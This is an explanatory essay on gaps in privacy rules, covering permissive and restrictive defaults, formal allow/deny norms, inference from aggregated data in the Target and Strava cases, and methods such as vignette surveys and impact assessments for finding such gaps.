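Whether an act that the rules do not mention is permitted depends on what "permitted" means. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, from whom Chopra and Singh take their conception of norms, distinguished weak from strong permission in *Norm and Action* (1963). Strong permission requires a norm that grants it. An act is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it, even if nobody has ever considered the act.

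The distinction between weak and express permission matters when the rules change. Suppose a regulator bans the recording of conversations in cars. If the manufacturer had only a weak permission to record them, because no rule prohibited it, the ban ends that permission without contradicting any earlier rule. If an earlier norm expressly allowed the recording, the two norms conflict, and somebody has to repeal one or decide which prevails. Some philosophers doubt that express permissions do much more than cancel prohibitions, but even on their view, the regulator would have something to cancel only in the second case.

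In *Normative Systems* (1971), Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin gave a method for finding cases that rules do not address. They list every combination of a set of relevant properties and check whether the norms supply an answer for each. A combination without an answer is a normative gap. Unlike a gap between rules and values, a normative gap need not harm anybody, and most things that rules do not mention are harmless.

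Alchourrón and Bulygin also recognised axiological gaps, in which the norms settle a case but leave out a property that should have made a difference. Frank's promise to share his location with his mother is an example, because it required him to share it regardless of whose home he was in. An outcome can therefore harm a value without breaking a rule either because the rules don't settle the case or because they settle it badly. A default for unmentioned acts affects only the cases that the rules don't settle.

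Lawyers often try to close normative gaps with the principle that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. Alchourrón and Bulygin objected that the principle has two readings. Write F(a) for "a norm forbids act a" and P(a) for "a norm allows act a". If "permitted" means weakly permitted, the principle is

not F(a) → not F(a)

which is true of any rules whatever and settles nothing. If it means strongly permitted, the principle is

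not F(a) → P(a)

which is a substantive claim, and false of any system that has normative gaps. It becomes true only if somebody with authority adopts it as a further rule. Criminal law does something close to this when it bars courts from punishing an act that no law had made a crime. So when a manufacturer defends its listening by pointing out that no norm forbids it, the defence either repeats that no norm forbids it or relies on a closure rule, and in the second case one can ask who adopted the rule and why.

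Judges face the same problem when no rule covers a dispute before them. *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure* (2024) is part of a long debate over whether judges in such cases exercise their own discretion or are still bound by law. One position is that a judge must dismiss any claim that no rule supports. A passenger who sued the manufacturer would then lose, just as she would if the legal system had expressly adopted the principle that whatever is not forbidden is permitted.

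### The same silence under two defaults

A system can adopt the opposite closure rule, which forbids whatever no norm allows. The table shows how both closure rules apply to the car's privacy norm, assuming that conversation is not operational information.

| What the manufacturer does | What the norm provides | Permissive default | Restrictive default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records operational information | Allows it | Permitted | Permitted |
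| Uses operational information itself | Nothing | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Shares operational information without consent | Forbids it | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Records conversation | Nothing | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Uses conversation itself | Nothing | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Shares conversation without consent | Nothing | Permitted | Forbidden |

The written norm settles two of the six cases. The other four depend on the default, so changing the default reverses all four verdicts even though the norm stays the same. One reversal looks too harsh, since it would be odd to authorise recording braking data that nobody may use. A court would probably treat obvious uses, such as diagnosing faults, as implicitly permitted.

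Legal systems commonly use both defaults, for different parties. A private citizen may generally do whatever the law does not forbid, whereas a public official needs a legal power to act. In privacy law, the default also varies by place. The GDPR sets a restrictive default by requiring a legal basis for each purpose for which personal data is used. American federal law has no equivalent requirement for personal data in general, and instead forbids particular practices or regulates particular industries. It limits this permissive default with open-ended standards such as the ban on unfair practices.

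### Allow norms and deny norms

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) gives the best-known formal version of the restrictive default for privacy. Helen Nissenbaum, who developed the theory of contextual integrity, co-wrote it. The paper expresses norms about the transmission of personal information in temporal logic, which can state conditions about past and future events, such as whether a patient has already consented. Its positive norms ("allow norms" for convenience) concern allowed transmissions, and its negative norms ("deny norms") concern disallowed ones.

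An allow norm states that a transmission may occur if some condition holds. A deny norm states that a transmission may occur only if some condition holds. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, give the rule for combining them: a transmission is acceptable if it satisfies at least one allow norm and every deny norm that applies. DeYoung and colleagues write this as a formula. Let maysend(p₁, p₂, m) mean that person or organisation p₁ may lawfully send message m to p₂. Let A₁, A₂ and so on be the conditions in the allow norms, and D₁, D₂ and so on the conditions in the deny norms. Then

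maysend(p₁, p₂, m) ⇔ (A₁ or A₂ or …) and (D₁ and D₂ and …)

and the system as a whole complies if, at every moment, anything that anyone sends is something they may send.

Two clauses of HIPAA show how the formula works. One, an allow norm, lets a hospital disclose health information for treatment. The other, a deny norm, requires the patient's authorisation for disclosing psychotherapy notes, with a few exceptions. If a hospital sends an X-ray to a surgeon for treatment, the transmission is lawful because it satisfies the allow norm and the deny norm does not apply. If it sends the surgeon psychotherapy notes without authorisation, and no exception applies, the transmission still satisfies the allow norm but is unlawful because it violates the deny norm. DeYoung and colleagues found that giving deny norms precedence matched the intent of both statutes, as Barth and colleagues had conjectured.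 If the hospital sends the X-ray to a carmaker that wants to advertise more comfortable seats, the transmission is also unlawful. No clause mentions carmakers, but no clause allows the disclosure, so the first bracket is false.

The effect is easiest to see in a system with no norms. The first bracket is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. When the list is empty, none holds, so the bracket is false and every transmission is unlawful. A permissive default uses the same formula without the first bracket, which leaves only a list of requirements. With no requirements to fail, the formula is true and every transmission is lawful.

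A more recent definition has no separate deny norms. *Context Reasoner* (2025), which trains language models to reason about privacy and safety rules, counts a flow of information as compliant if some transmission principle in the context allows it, given the subject, sender, recipient and type of information. Whoever writes the principles therefore has to build every exception into the permission it qualifies. The default is still restrictive, since a flow that no principle covers does not comply.

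In the car example, the formula would stop the advertising scheme at its first step, because the microphone passes the passenger's remark about the knee to the manufacturer and no norm allows that. But suppose the manufacturer persuades a regulator that speech counts as operational information, which the manufacturer is allowed to record. The formula would not then stop the company from matching the remark to an advertisement internally, because that is not a transmission. Datta and colleagues note that their later version of the logic can also express norms about how an organisation uses information. A restrictive default protects people only against the kinds of acts it covers, and any other act is allowed unless a rule forbids it.

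Many conditions are also hard to check because they depend on someone's purpose or belief. HIPAA lets a hospital alert the police to a death if it suspects that a crime was the cause, but an auditor cannot tell from a log of messages whether the hospital had that suspicion. DeYoung and colleagues estimated that organisations could enforce 12 of 15 GLBA clauses and 47 of 84 HIPAA clauses with little or no auditing of individual transmissions. For the others, Datta and colleagues propose an audit in which software treats each fact as true, false or unknown, checks as much of the policy as it can, and leaves the remaining conditions for later evidence or a human auditor. The message may already have been sent by then, so a system meant to forbid any message that no norm allows may in practice let through messages it cannot yet classify.

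### What forbidding by default costs

A restrictive default blocks harmless new uses along with harmful ones. *The VACCINE Framework for Building DLP Systems* (2017) describes software that stops confidential information from leaking out of an organisation, and guarantees that the system "allows exactly those flows that adhere to the given contextual information norms". One of its examples of a breach is a professor who passes a student's medical information to a teaching assistant. The system is meant to block this, but it would also block the professor from telling the assistant that a student with a broken wrist needs extra time, unless someone had written a norm allowing it. The student might well want the assistant to know.

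A parked car's microphone might pick up a child crying inside on a hot day. Under a restrictive default, the manufacturer could not use the recording to alert the owner until somebody had written a norm allowing it, and the need for that norm may become obvious only after an accident.

Rule-makers therefore have to foresee harmful acts under a permissive default and useful acts under a restrictive one. Each harmful act they miss can become a gap. HIPAA's default is restrictive, so its drafters had to write separate permissions for reporting domestic violence and for alerting the police to a suspicious death, although few people would object to either in principle. Hart's argument that nobody can foresee every case applies equally to both defaults.

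However, mistakenly blocking a harmless use is easier to notice than mistakenly allowing a harmful one. A company that cannot launch a harmless product knows what stopped it, and has the money and motive to ask for a change. A passenger whose conversation was used to choose an advertisement may never find out. This favours a restrictive default where harm is hard to notice and hard to reverse. The case for such a default is much weaker for uses that people can see and stop, or where delay leads to deaths.

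The restrictive default also does not guarantee that the allow norms are good. Organisations that need permission for everything have a reason to seek very broad permissions, such as one to process data "to improve our services". A norm like that would cover the listening car, giving the manufacturer a strong permission where it previously had a weak one. The passenger would be no better off, and the rule that disadvantages her would be harder to change.

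The formula also assumes that someone has written the norms down. *Implicit Contextual Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2015) points out that Barth and colleagues assume explicit norms, well-known contexts and participants with definite roles. A hospital nearly meets those conditions. On a social network, the same reader may be a friend, a colleague and a cousin, and people rely on norms that nobody has stated. If engineers applied the formula there using only the written norms on who may tell what to whom, it would block nearly every message.

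## How permitted steps add up to a harmful outcome

The formula for allow and deny norms tests each message separately, regardless of what someone can learn from all of them together. Its conditions can refer to past events, so a drafter could forbid anyone to send a third record to a company that already holds two. But most rules apply to one act at a time, so a series of permitted acts can still harm privacy or another value.

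### Inferring what nobody disclosed

Suppose a retailer has 10,000 customers, and 2 per cent of them have a medical condition they have not told the retailer about. The retailer is allowed to record what customers buy. Half of the customers with the condition buy a certain vitamin, compared with a tenth of the others. The purchase is therefore five times as common among customers with the condition, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 5. Two other products have the same ratio. Assume that the three purchases are independent within each group, so that buying one product makes a customer no more or less likely to buy another.

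| Customers who bought | With the condition | Without it | Probability of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| The first product | 100 | 980 | 9% |
| The first two | 50 | 98 | 34% |
| All three | 25 | 9.8 | 72% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result. The odds of having the condition start at 2 to 98, and each purchase multiplies them by 5:

(2/98) × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125/49 ≈ 2.55

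Odds of 2.55 to 1 are a probability of 2.55/3.55, or about 72 per cent. Suppose a regulator forbids retailers from keeping any record that by itself raises the probability of an illness above 10 per cent. Each of these purchases raises it only to 9 per cent, so the retailer could keep all three.

Real purchases are often correlated, which usually weakens the inference. If the shop sells the three products only as a set, the second and third add no information and the probability stays at 9 per cent. If the purchases are partly correlated, so that the second and third each have a likelihood ratio of only 2 given the earlier ones, the combined ratio is 20 and the probability is 29 per cent. A retailer that ignored the correlation would still calculate 72 per cent. Correlation can also strengthen an inference, for instance if healthy customers hardly ever buy all three together.

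Even with independent signals, the retailer would find only 25 of the 200 people with the condition, and more than a quarter of those it picked out would be healthy. That may be accurate enough for mailing coupons, because a wasted coupon costs little. It would be a poor basis for refusing someone a job or insurance, and a false inference would harm the healthy people.

### Target's pregnancy score

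The American retailer Target built a model of this kind. *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012) reports that Target's marketers asked the statistician Andrew Pole in 2002 whether he could tell that a customer was pregnant even if she didn't want the company to know. Pole began with Target's baby-shower registry, where women had volunteered their due dates, and studied how their shopping changed. A colleague noticed that they bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester. Pole could use purchases of about 25 products to give each shopper a pregnancy score and estimate her due date. He scored every regular female shopper in Target's national database and produced a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

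Pole told Duhigg that Target was very careful to comply with privacy law, but that a company could follow the law and still make people "queasy". An unnamed Target executive said that some women had reacted badly to test mailings. The company then put advertisements for lawn mowers and wineglasses beside those for nappies and baby clothes so that the selection looked random, and the women used the coupons. Target told Duhigg that it complied with all federal and state laws. It also said that almost all of his statements contained inaccuracies, but declined to identify them.

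If Target was right about the law, this was a gap, and its own staff had noticed it. Their fix stopped the complaints but gave the women no more privacy. A company that counted complaints to find gaps would have concluded that it had closed this one.

The most famous part of the story is less certain. An employee told Duhigg that a man had complained to a Target store near Minneapolis about the baby coupons his teenage daughter was getting, and later apologised because she was pregnant. Duhigg does not name the employee or the family, and nothing he reports shows that the model had selected her. Machine Learning Times' *Did Target Really Predict a Teen’s Pregnancy?* gives the doubts of Eric Siegel, who chaired the conference where Pole presented his work in 2010. One of its arguments is that Target disguised its baby advertisements, so the mailing should not have caught the father's eye.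 That is persuasive only if Target was already disguising them, and Duhigg does not date either event precisely. The AI Incident Database's *Target didn’t figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father* (2020) raises a stronger objection, that some baby coupons would have reached pregnant teenagers even if Target had posted them at random. The anecdote therefore cannot show how accurate the model was. The evidence that Target tried to predict pregnancy comes from Pole and does not depend on the anecdote.

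### The Strava heatmap

A record of one run round a park reveals little. Strava, whose app records exercise by GPS, combined more than a billion activities from over 10 million people, according to Cycling Weekly's *Strava unveils stunning new global heatmap, showing more than one billion activities*. The resulting world heatmap shows the busiest routes brightest. Strava published it in November 2017, according to US senators Coons and Flake (2018) in *Sens. Coons, Flake press Strava CEO on privacy, data-security failures*.

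Strava included its users' data in the map by default but let them opt out. According to road.cc (2018), the company said it left out activities marked as private and the privacy zones that users could draw around places such as their homes. If that is correct, Strava followed its own rules. It is less clear how far its users had agreed to the map. Coons and Flake wrote that many seemed confused by the opt-out or unaware of what the app was tracking. Strava's chief executive, James Quarles, replied that people recorded their location to analyse or share it, and called the company's use of the data "really explicit", according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. But someone who shares a run with friends has not obviously agreed to put it on a public map of the world.

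On 27 January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that American military bases were easy to identify on Strava's activity map. In North America and Europe, the data was hard to read because there were so many users, but in a war zone almost the only people with fitness trackers were soldiers and aid workers, as Fortune (2018) explained. Even one soldier's patrol route could appear, according to Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018). Satellite images already showed most of the sites, so it was more serious that the map revealed how people moved around them. Strava had removed its users' names, but this could not protect a base, because the sensitive information was about the base itself.

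Strava responded by changing its settings and the map. Engadget's *Strava simplified how to opt out of its heat map data collection* (2018) reports that in February the company moved the heatmap opt-out to the first page of its privacy settings. C4ISRNET's *What is the half-life on a map?* (2018) reports that in March Strava hid routes that only a few people had used, began refreshing the map monthly to drop data that users had since made private, and showed street-level detail only to registered users. The last change did little because anyone could register. Hiding little-used routes could conceal a lone guard's circuit, but not a perimeter road where fifty soldiers run. None of the changes affected existing copies of the old map.

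Some people's homes also remained exposed. In *Heat Marks the Spot*, Childs, Nolting and Das (2023) captured images of the map across Arkansas, Ohio and North Carolina and used software to find traces that led from a street to a house. They compared these with the registered voting addresses of Strava users. For a user with 308 activities, the average, there was a 37.5 per cent chance that such a trace lay within 100 metres of home. Some of the matches were false, including 3 of the 20 they checked by hand, and a stalker would often have had to visit several places to find the right one.

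Strava replied that the map shows no activity unless several people have exercised in an area, according to Cycling Weekly's *Strava's global heatmap could reveal the location of your home*. Such a threshold protects users less if it applies to a whole neighbourhood than if it applies to each path, and Childs and colleagues recommended a minimum number of users per path. In 2018 Strava also said in its defence that it excluded privacy zones. Childs and colleagues cite an August 2022 statement in which the company said it would now include data from users' hidden zones in its aggregated data if the user had shared the activity with followers or the public.

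Individual posts can reveal as much as the map. Task & Purpose (2026) reported in August that hundreds of American service members in the Middle East were still sharing their locations on fitness apps. Vesti.bg's *Абсурден гаф* (2026), which summarises the Sky News investigation behind that report, describes a naval contractor in Bahrain who regularly recorded runs around his base. After two days without a post, he recorded a run around the grounds of a hotel, so a reader could infer that staff had left the base. Nobody has proved that Iran used such posts to choose targets. The military had tried to prohibit this sharing, so any service member who posted against orders was breaking a rule, but those whose runs appeared on the 2018 map may not have been.

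### Data that pass through many companies

Strava could at least change its map, because it held all the data. When several companies each handle part of the data, it's possible that none of them controls the outcome.

Commercial location data often pass through several companies before reaching the final buyer. A soldier lets a weather app use his location. The app passes it to an advertising company along with his phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same phone across apps. The advertising company sells the data to a data broker, which merges them with data from other apps and sells the result. The app has the soldier's permission, the advertising company has a contract with the app, and the broker sells no names. But the final buyer can see which phones spend every night inside a base.

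In April 2026, US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, disclosed that it had received several reports of adversaries exploiting location data, according to Satter's *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* (2026). Dawn's *Pentagon says US military personnel reportedly being targeted using location data* (2026) notes that Central Command said adversaries were using the data to target or watch American personnel, but gave no details. A bipartisan group of legislators called the disclosure the first official confirmation that US forces had been targeted in an active war zone. They warned that the data could reveal troops' gathering places and routines, which an enemy could use to aim missiles or place roadside bombs.

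The sale of data about soldiers is better documented than its use against them. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (2023), Justin Sherman and colleagues at Duke University bought identifiable records about serving personnel for as little as 12 cents each. Lawfare points out that hostile buyers can purchase commercial data openly or by deception. However, L'Orient Today reports that no specific case directly links Iranian targeting of US troops to advertising data. Central Command's message did not name the companies involved, so nobody can use it to check whether each company followed its rules.

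Since 2024, federal law has barred data brokers from selling Americans' precise location data to Iran or to companies it controls. A broker that sells to an Iranian front company breaks that rule, perhaps without knowing it. If the broker instead sells to an independent foreign dealer who then sells to Iran, it may be harder to prove that the broker broke the rule, even though Iran still gets the data.

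Chopra and Singh still want someone to be accountable, but it is hard to say who that is here, because the norms that bind each company in the chain cover only its own dealings. Unless another norm makes one of them responsible for where the data end up, each can truthfully say that it did what its rules required. General Motors, by contrast, had made promises to the customers whose driving data it sold to insurers through intermediaries, so those customers could at least complain about the company.

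### Whether stricter consent would help

One objection is that these harms result from weak consent, and that companies should have to ask separately, in plain words, for every use of personal data. This would have helped Target's customers. The company knew what it wanted to infer, so it could have asked each woman for permission to estimate whether she was pregnant. Consent to the recording of purchases would not have been enough, because Target used what it learned from women on the registry, who had volunteered their due dates, to score women who had told it nothing.

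Strava's case is harder because the company had not foreseen the inference. Quarles said the company had not expected the data to include sensitive information, because people shared it voluntarily. A consent form can't describe a risk that nobody has thought of. Even if it could, a soldier who agreed to share his own data could not consent on behalf of everyone else at his base.

People are poor at anticipating the inferences that existing tools can make. In *Beyond PII*, Synthia Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 240 Americans to judge what a language model could infer about a writer from short pieces of text. The participants did only slightly better than chance. When they rewrote the texts to prevent the inference, they succeeded 28 per cent of the time. They most often paraphrased, which was the least effective method because the revealing detail usually survives a change of wording. Making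 the text more general or ambiguous worked better.

The inferences can be accurate. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues had language models guess attributes such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit comments, and the best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. In one of their examples, a commuter can reveal their city without naming it by complaining about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. Newer models are more capable, so this figure probably understates what is now possible. Wang and colleagues' survey covered text, and people might be better or worse at foreseeing what their purchases or movements reveal.

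Professionals can miss the problem too. Siegel recalls that he looked round the audience in 2010 as Pole described predicting pregnancy, and saw no reaction. By the time he recommended the example to Duhigg, he had almost stopped thinking about privacy.

A rule can instead restrict what a company may infer, whatever data it uses. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice took a step in this direction when it held that data count as sensitive if they indirectly reveal a sensitive fact, as a spouse's name may reveal someone's sexual orientation. Such a rule protects people even if they don't foresee the inference, but legislators still have to decide in advance which facts are sensitive. The GDPR's list includes health and sexual orientation but not the location of a military base, which isn't personal data.

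## Comparing what people expect with what the rules allow

People foresee few of the inferences that software can draw from their data, so asking them about a planned system will not reveal every harm it might do. But they can say whether they would object to a particular use of information once someone describes it. Designers can collect these judgements before releasing a system and compare them with its rules. If people reject a use that the rules allow, the rules probably have a gap.

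### Whom to ask

Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing value sensitive design in the 1990s as a way of taking human values into account throughout the design of a technology. Designers using it start by listing everyone the system affects, both the direct stakeholders who use it and the indirect stakeholders who don't. A direct stakeholder need not make any decisions. A robotaxi passenger, for example, uses the car but has no say in what it records.

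In the listening car, an owner who sets the privacy options and a passenger who asks the car to turn up the heating are both direct stakeholders. A second passenger who only talks to the first is an indirect stakeholder, because the microphone picks up his voice although he never addresses the car. If his sister phones him during the ride and he takes the call over the car's speakers, she is an indirect stakeholder too. She may be in a different country, cannot see a notice in the cabin, and may not know that he is in a car. A manufacturer that surveys its customers will hear from the owner but not from the sister.

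*The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) includes communities and society at large among the indirect stakeholders. Designers can't interview everyone, so they have to choose whom to interview, and their choice affects which gaps they can find. Strava, for example, could have asked thousands of runners about its heatmap without speaking to anyone responsible for a military base.

### Drawing out values

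Critics of value sensitive design object that it doesn't commit designers to an ethical theory, so it gives them no way to tell a moral value from a preference. For example, a passenger may dislike both the colour of the seats and the recording of her conversation, but only the recording is a moral reason to change the rules. Friedman and her co-author David Hendry let designers choose a theory.

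The engineering association IEEE is more definite in IEEE 7000-2021, its standard for addressing ethical concerns during system design, which the International Organization for Standardization adopted in 2022. As Bednar and Spiekermann explain, a team following this approach considers a planned system from the standpoint of three theories:

- Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences, so the team lists the harms and benefits for each stakeholder if the system came into wide use. For the listening car, these would include cheaper rides and leaked health information.
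- Virtue ethics is about good character, so the team asks how the system might change people's character in the long run. Passengers might become guarded with their friends.
- Deontology is about duty, so team members ask which of their own principles they consider universally important and whether the system threatens them. One might be that nobody should profit from a private conversation without the speakers' agreement.

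The team then ranks the values it has found and derives requirements from them.

Spiekermann's own design method informed the standard, and she and Bednar have tried out the three theories in two studies. In *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), 71 young IT professionals in training applied the theories to early designs for one real product and two fictitious ones. Each theory brought out different issues, but the participants concentrated on values that were already prominent or that concern individuals, and neglected social and environmental issues. A team with the same bias could easily miss a harm like the Strava heatmap's, which affected everyone at a base and not just the runners.

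The 2023 study compared the three ethical theories with product roadmapping, in which a company plans features around its market, its competitors and the technology it expects to have. The products were an app for bicycle couriers, a smart teddy bear and a telemedicine system. Participants came up with more than three times as many ideas about values with the theories as with roadmapping. They also covered more kinds of value and anticipated harm to a broader range of people.

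Roadmapping is a weak comparison because it does not involve considering harm. The participants also had three theories to prompt them, and a plain question such as "Whom could this hurt?" might have produced much of the same benefit. A longer list of values also does not show that a team has found more gaps. To find a gap, the team has to describe what the system will do precisely enough to check it against a rule.

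### The five parameters of a flow

Contextual integrity provides such a description for privacy. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of Privacy Regulation* (Apthorpe, Varghese and Feamster, 2019) defines a flow of information by five parameters: its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes from sender to recipient. In the paper's example, someone may be happy for a search engine to collect her browsing history to improve her results, but not to target advertisements. Only the transmission principle differs between the two flows. Barth and colleagues built their formal model on the same theory, and researchers also use the theory in privacy tests for AI agents.

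The table describes three things that can happen to what a passenger says in a car.

| Parameter | Talking to a friend | Giving a voice command | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sender** | The passenger | The passenger | The car |
| **Recipient** | Her friend | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| **Subject** | The passenger | The passenger | The passenger |
| **Type of information** | Her bad knee | Her destination | Her bad knee |
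| **Transmission principle** | In confidence | To carry out her request | To choose advertisements, without her agreement |

Describing a rule in the same terms shows what it leaves open. Chopra and Singh's norm on recording specifies a recipient (the manufacturer), a type of information (operational) and a transmission principle (the owner's authorisation). It does not specify a subject, so it does not distinguish information about the owner from information about a passenger. If the passenger had been talking about her neighbour's knee, the subject would be someone outside the car.

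Nissenbaum's test for a new practice, set out in *Privacy in Context* (2010), starts with a description of the information flow the practice creates. The analyst identifies the context and the norms people already follow in it. If the new flow departs from those norms in any respect, the analyst treats it as a violation unless somebody can justify it. The analyst then considers its wider moral and political effects, such as harm to individuals, loss of freedom and unequal power. Finally, the analyst asks whether the practice serves the purposes and values of the context itself. A new flow can pass the test if it serves them better than the old norms did.

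People in a taxi accept that the driver may overhear them, but they do not expect him to sell what he hears. The advertising scheme changes the recipient and the transmission principle, so it needs a justification. The manufacturer could point to cheaper fares, but passengers might talk less freely, and the company would learn about their illnesses while they learned nothing about its records. Advertising also does not serve the purpose of the ride, which includes getting passengers to their destination safely. A microphone that listened for cries for help after a crash would break with the old norms too, but it would be much easier to justify because it serves that purpose.

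### Vignette surveys

An analyst can be wrong about what passengers find acceptable. Researchers can check with a vignette survey, in which people rate short descriptions of situations. Each description specifies the five parameters, and the researchers compare the ratings of descriptions that differ in only one.

Suppose people use a scale from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable) to rate a car that sends a passenger's remarks about her health to its manufacturer. The average rating is 0.9 when the stated purpose is to carry out her spoken request and −1.1 when it is to choose advertisements. Nothing else in the description changes, so the purpose accounts for the 2-point difference. If the rules allow both flows, the second is probably a gap in the rules. The comparison can also reveal a rule that forbids something nearly everyone would accept.

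Even with one sender, a survey that covered three subjects (the owner, a passenger and a caller), four types of information, three recipients and five transmission principles would need 3 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 180 vignettes. Researchers therefore give each person only part of the set. In a 2018 survey by Apthorpe and colleagues, 1,731 people together rated 3,840 flows from connected devices in the home.

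### Connected toys

Apthorpe and colleagues used this method to test the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which generally requires online services to notify parents and obtain their verifiable consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The researchers wrote 15 conditions, such as "if the information is kept secure", based mainly on the FTC's compliance guidance. They combined these with five devices (including a smart doll and a toy robot), twelve types of information and two recipients (the manufacturer and a third-party service provider). They dropped unrealistic combinations, such as a speaker recording a child's heart rate, which left 1,056 flows. Some flows had no condition, for comparison.

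Each parent rated the flows for one device and one type of information, such as when a child used a smart doll. The researchers received 296 responses and removed 101, mostly because respondents failed an attention check, leaving 195 American parents.

Parents' views mostly matched the law. On average, parents rated flows with one of the conditions 0.73 points higher than the same flows without any, and usually as acceptable. Conditions about notice and consent scored 0.43 points higher than conditions about confidentiality and security. Parents were less accepting when the only condition was that the toy's privacy policy permitted the flow. They also objected to using almost every type of information for contextual advertising. This is consistent with the law, which lets companies use identifiers such as cookies for such advertising without a parent's consent, but doesn't extend that exception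 to any of the information in the survey.

Parents' ratings differed from the law on children's birthdays. Flows involving a birthday had negative average ratings under 10 of the 15 conditions, although only 11 parents rated them. The other difference concerned recipients. Parents were more willing for information to go to a manufacturer than to a third party, and Apthorpe and colleagues point out that COPPA does not distinguish between kinds of third party. A company that parents would not accept might therefore obtain a child's data lawfully. The worry is reasonable, but the survey did not test it directly because it described only one kind of third party.

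The FTC has since tightened this part of the rule, and says companies must now obtain separate parental consent before disclosing a child's information to third parties. Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement new compliance obligations take effect* gives the compliance deadline as 22 April 2026. However, according to an industry group's summary, The Toy Association's *Updated COPPA Rule Requirements Take Effect April 22* (2026), adding a new third-party recipient does not by itself require fresh consent. If so, a parent may agree to disclosure with one recipient in mind, and the company may later add another without asking again.

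The survey is better evidence about the law as a whole than about any single flow, because each flow had only about six ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the average of six has a standard error of 1.2/√6, or about 0.5. A flow that parents in general consider neutral could easily average half a point higher or lower in the survey. Averages can also hide objections. If four parents rate a flow 2 and two rate it −2, the average is 0.67, which looks acceptable even though a third of the parents reject the flow completely. Since a conflict with one stakeholder's stated value is enough to create a gap, designers should look at the lowest ratings as well as the average.

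The vignettes also match the law only loosely, because each includes a single condition while COPPA imposes several. A company that keeps a child's data secure but never asks for consent breaks the law, so a low rating for security alone would not show that people object to something the law allows. To test that, a survey would have to describe a toy that meets all of COPPA's requirements.

### Owners and passengers

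Interviews can uncover misunderstandings that a rating scale would miss. *Privacy Perceptions in Sensor-Powered Smart Vehicle Cabins* (Li, Yu and Yang, 2026) reports interviews with 18 people, averaging 100 minutes each, about sensors in a personal car, a rental car and a ride-hailing car. Participants considered each case both as the car's owner and as someone who did not own it. The recruitment material did not mention privacy, to avoid prompting concerns.

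Many participants felt that the car's owner also owned the data, including data about passengers. Owners felt responsible for protecting their passengers, while people using someone else's car often thought they would need the owner's permission to see or control their own data. Several participants were surprised that the manufacturer might also have access. A passenger who trusts her brother may therefore speak freely in his car without realising that he does not control the recording. If a survey asked whether she minded the microphone in his car, her answer would mostly reflect her trust in him.

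Owners may not know enough to inform their passengers either. One participant described giving a lift to someone who noticed the cabin camera and asked whether it was monitoring him. The participant reassured him without knowing the answer. This is a good reason to interview passengers separately rather than rely on owners to represent them.

The participants' views also depended on who was in the car and what the recording was for. One disliked cabin cameras but accepted the one his sister used to watch her baby. Some people were more comfortable with sensors when riding with strangers than with friends, because a recording could settle a dispute. One ride-hailing driver had refused a passenger's request for an illegal U-turn, and when the passenger complained, he used a recording to defend himself. A rule that simply allowed or banned recording in cars would fit these views badly.

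Participants worried most about cameras and microphones and less about sensors that measure heart rate or breathing. Most were unaware that such signals can reveal health conditions. A designer who asked them to rank sensors by sensitivity would get answers that reflect this lack of knowledge, and might leave the rules on physiological data too weak. Li and colleagues present their findings as exploratory. All the participants were between 22 and 34 and had driven in both China and Canada, so other groups may have different views.

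### Impact assessments

European law requires some organisations to look for possible harm before using personal data or an AI system. Since May 2018, the GDPR has required a data protection impact assessment for any processing likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and identify the risks and the measures that would reduce them. It must also seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate". A plan to record cabin conversations for advertising would almost certainly need such an assessment.

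The EU's AI Act also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from certain users of high-risk AI systems, including public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must identify which groups the system is likely to affect and what specific harms those groups may suffer. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has moved the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the systems that need this assessment. A carmaker choosing advertisements for its passengers would not normally have to carry one out.

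Both assessments could find gaps, because they cover harm to people as well as compliance with existing rules. The main criticism is that an organisation can carry one out for show. *Technocracy, pseudoscience & performative compliance* (Balsa, 2023) criticises a method published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on these grounds, and extends the argument to assessments under the GDPR. The NIST method defines privacy risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its impact. Balsa goes through the method step by step and finds many points where an organisation can use its discretion to reach a convenient result.

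The risk score depends on which harm the carmaker chooses to assess. Suppose it scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 10 and multiplies them. If it defines the harm as a stranger learning about the passenger's knee, it might give a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 6, for a risk of 6. If it defines the harm as the manufacturer learning about her knee, the likelihood is 10 and the risk is 60, even though the microphone and software are the same. NIST does not commit to a definition of privacy, so the method provides no rule for choosing the harm.

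An organisation also decides where its system ends. Balsa notes that the natural boundary includes only the processes the organisation controls. The developer of a weather app could then assess how the app handles location data without considering the broker who buys the data two steps later. A regulator would struggle to prove either choice wrong, because nobody has developed models of privacy harm comparable to toxicologists' models of poisons.

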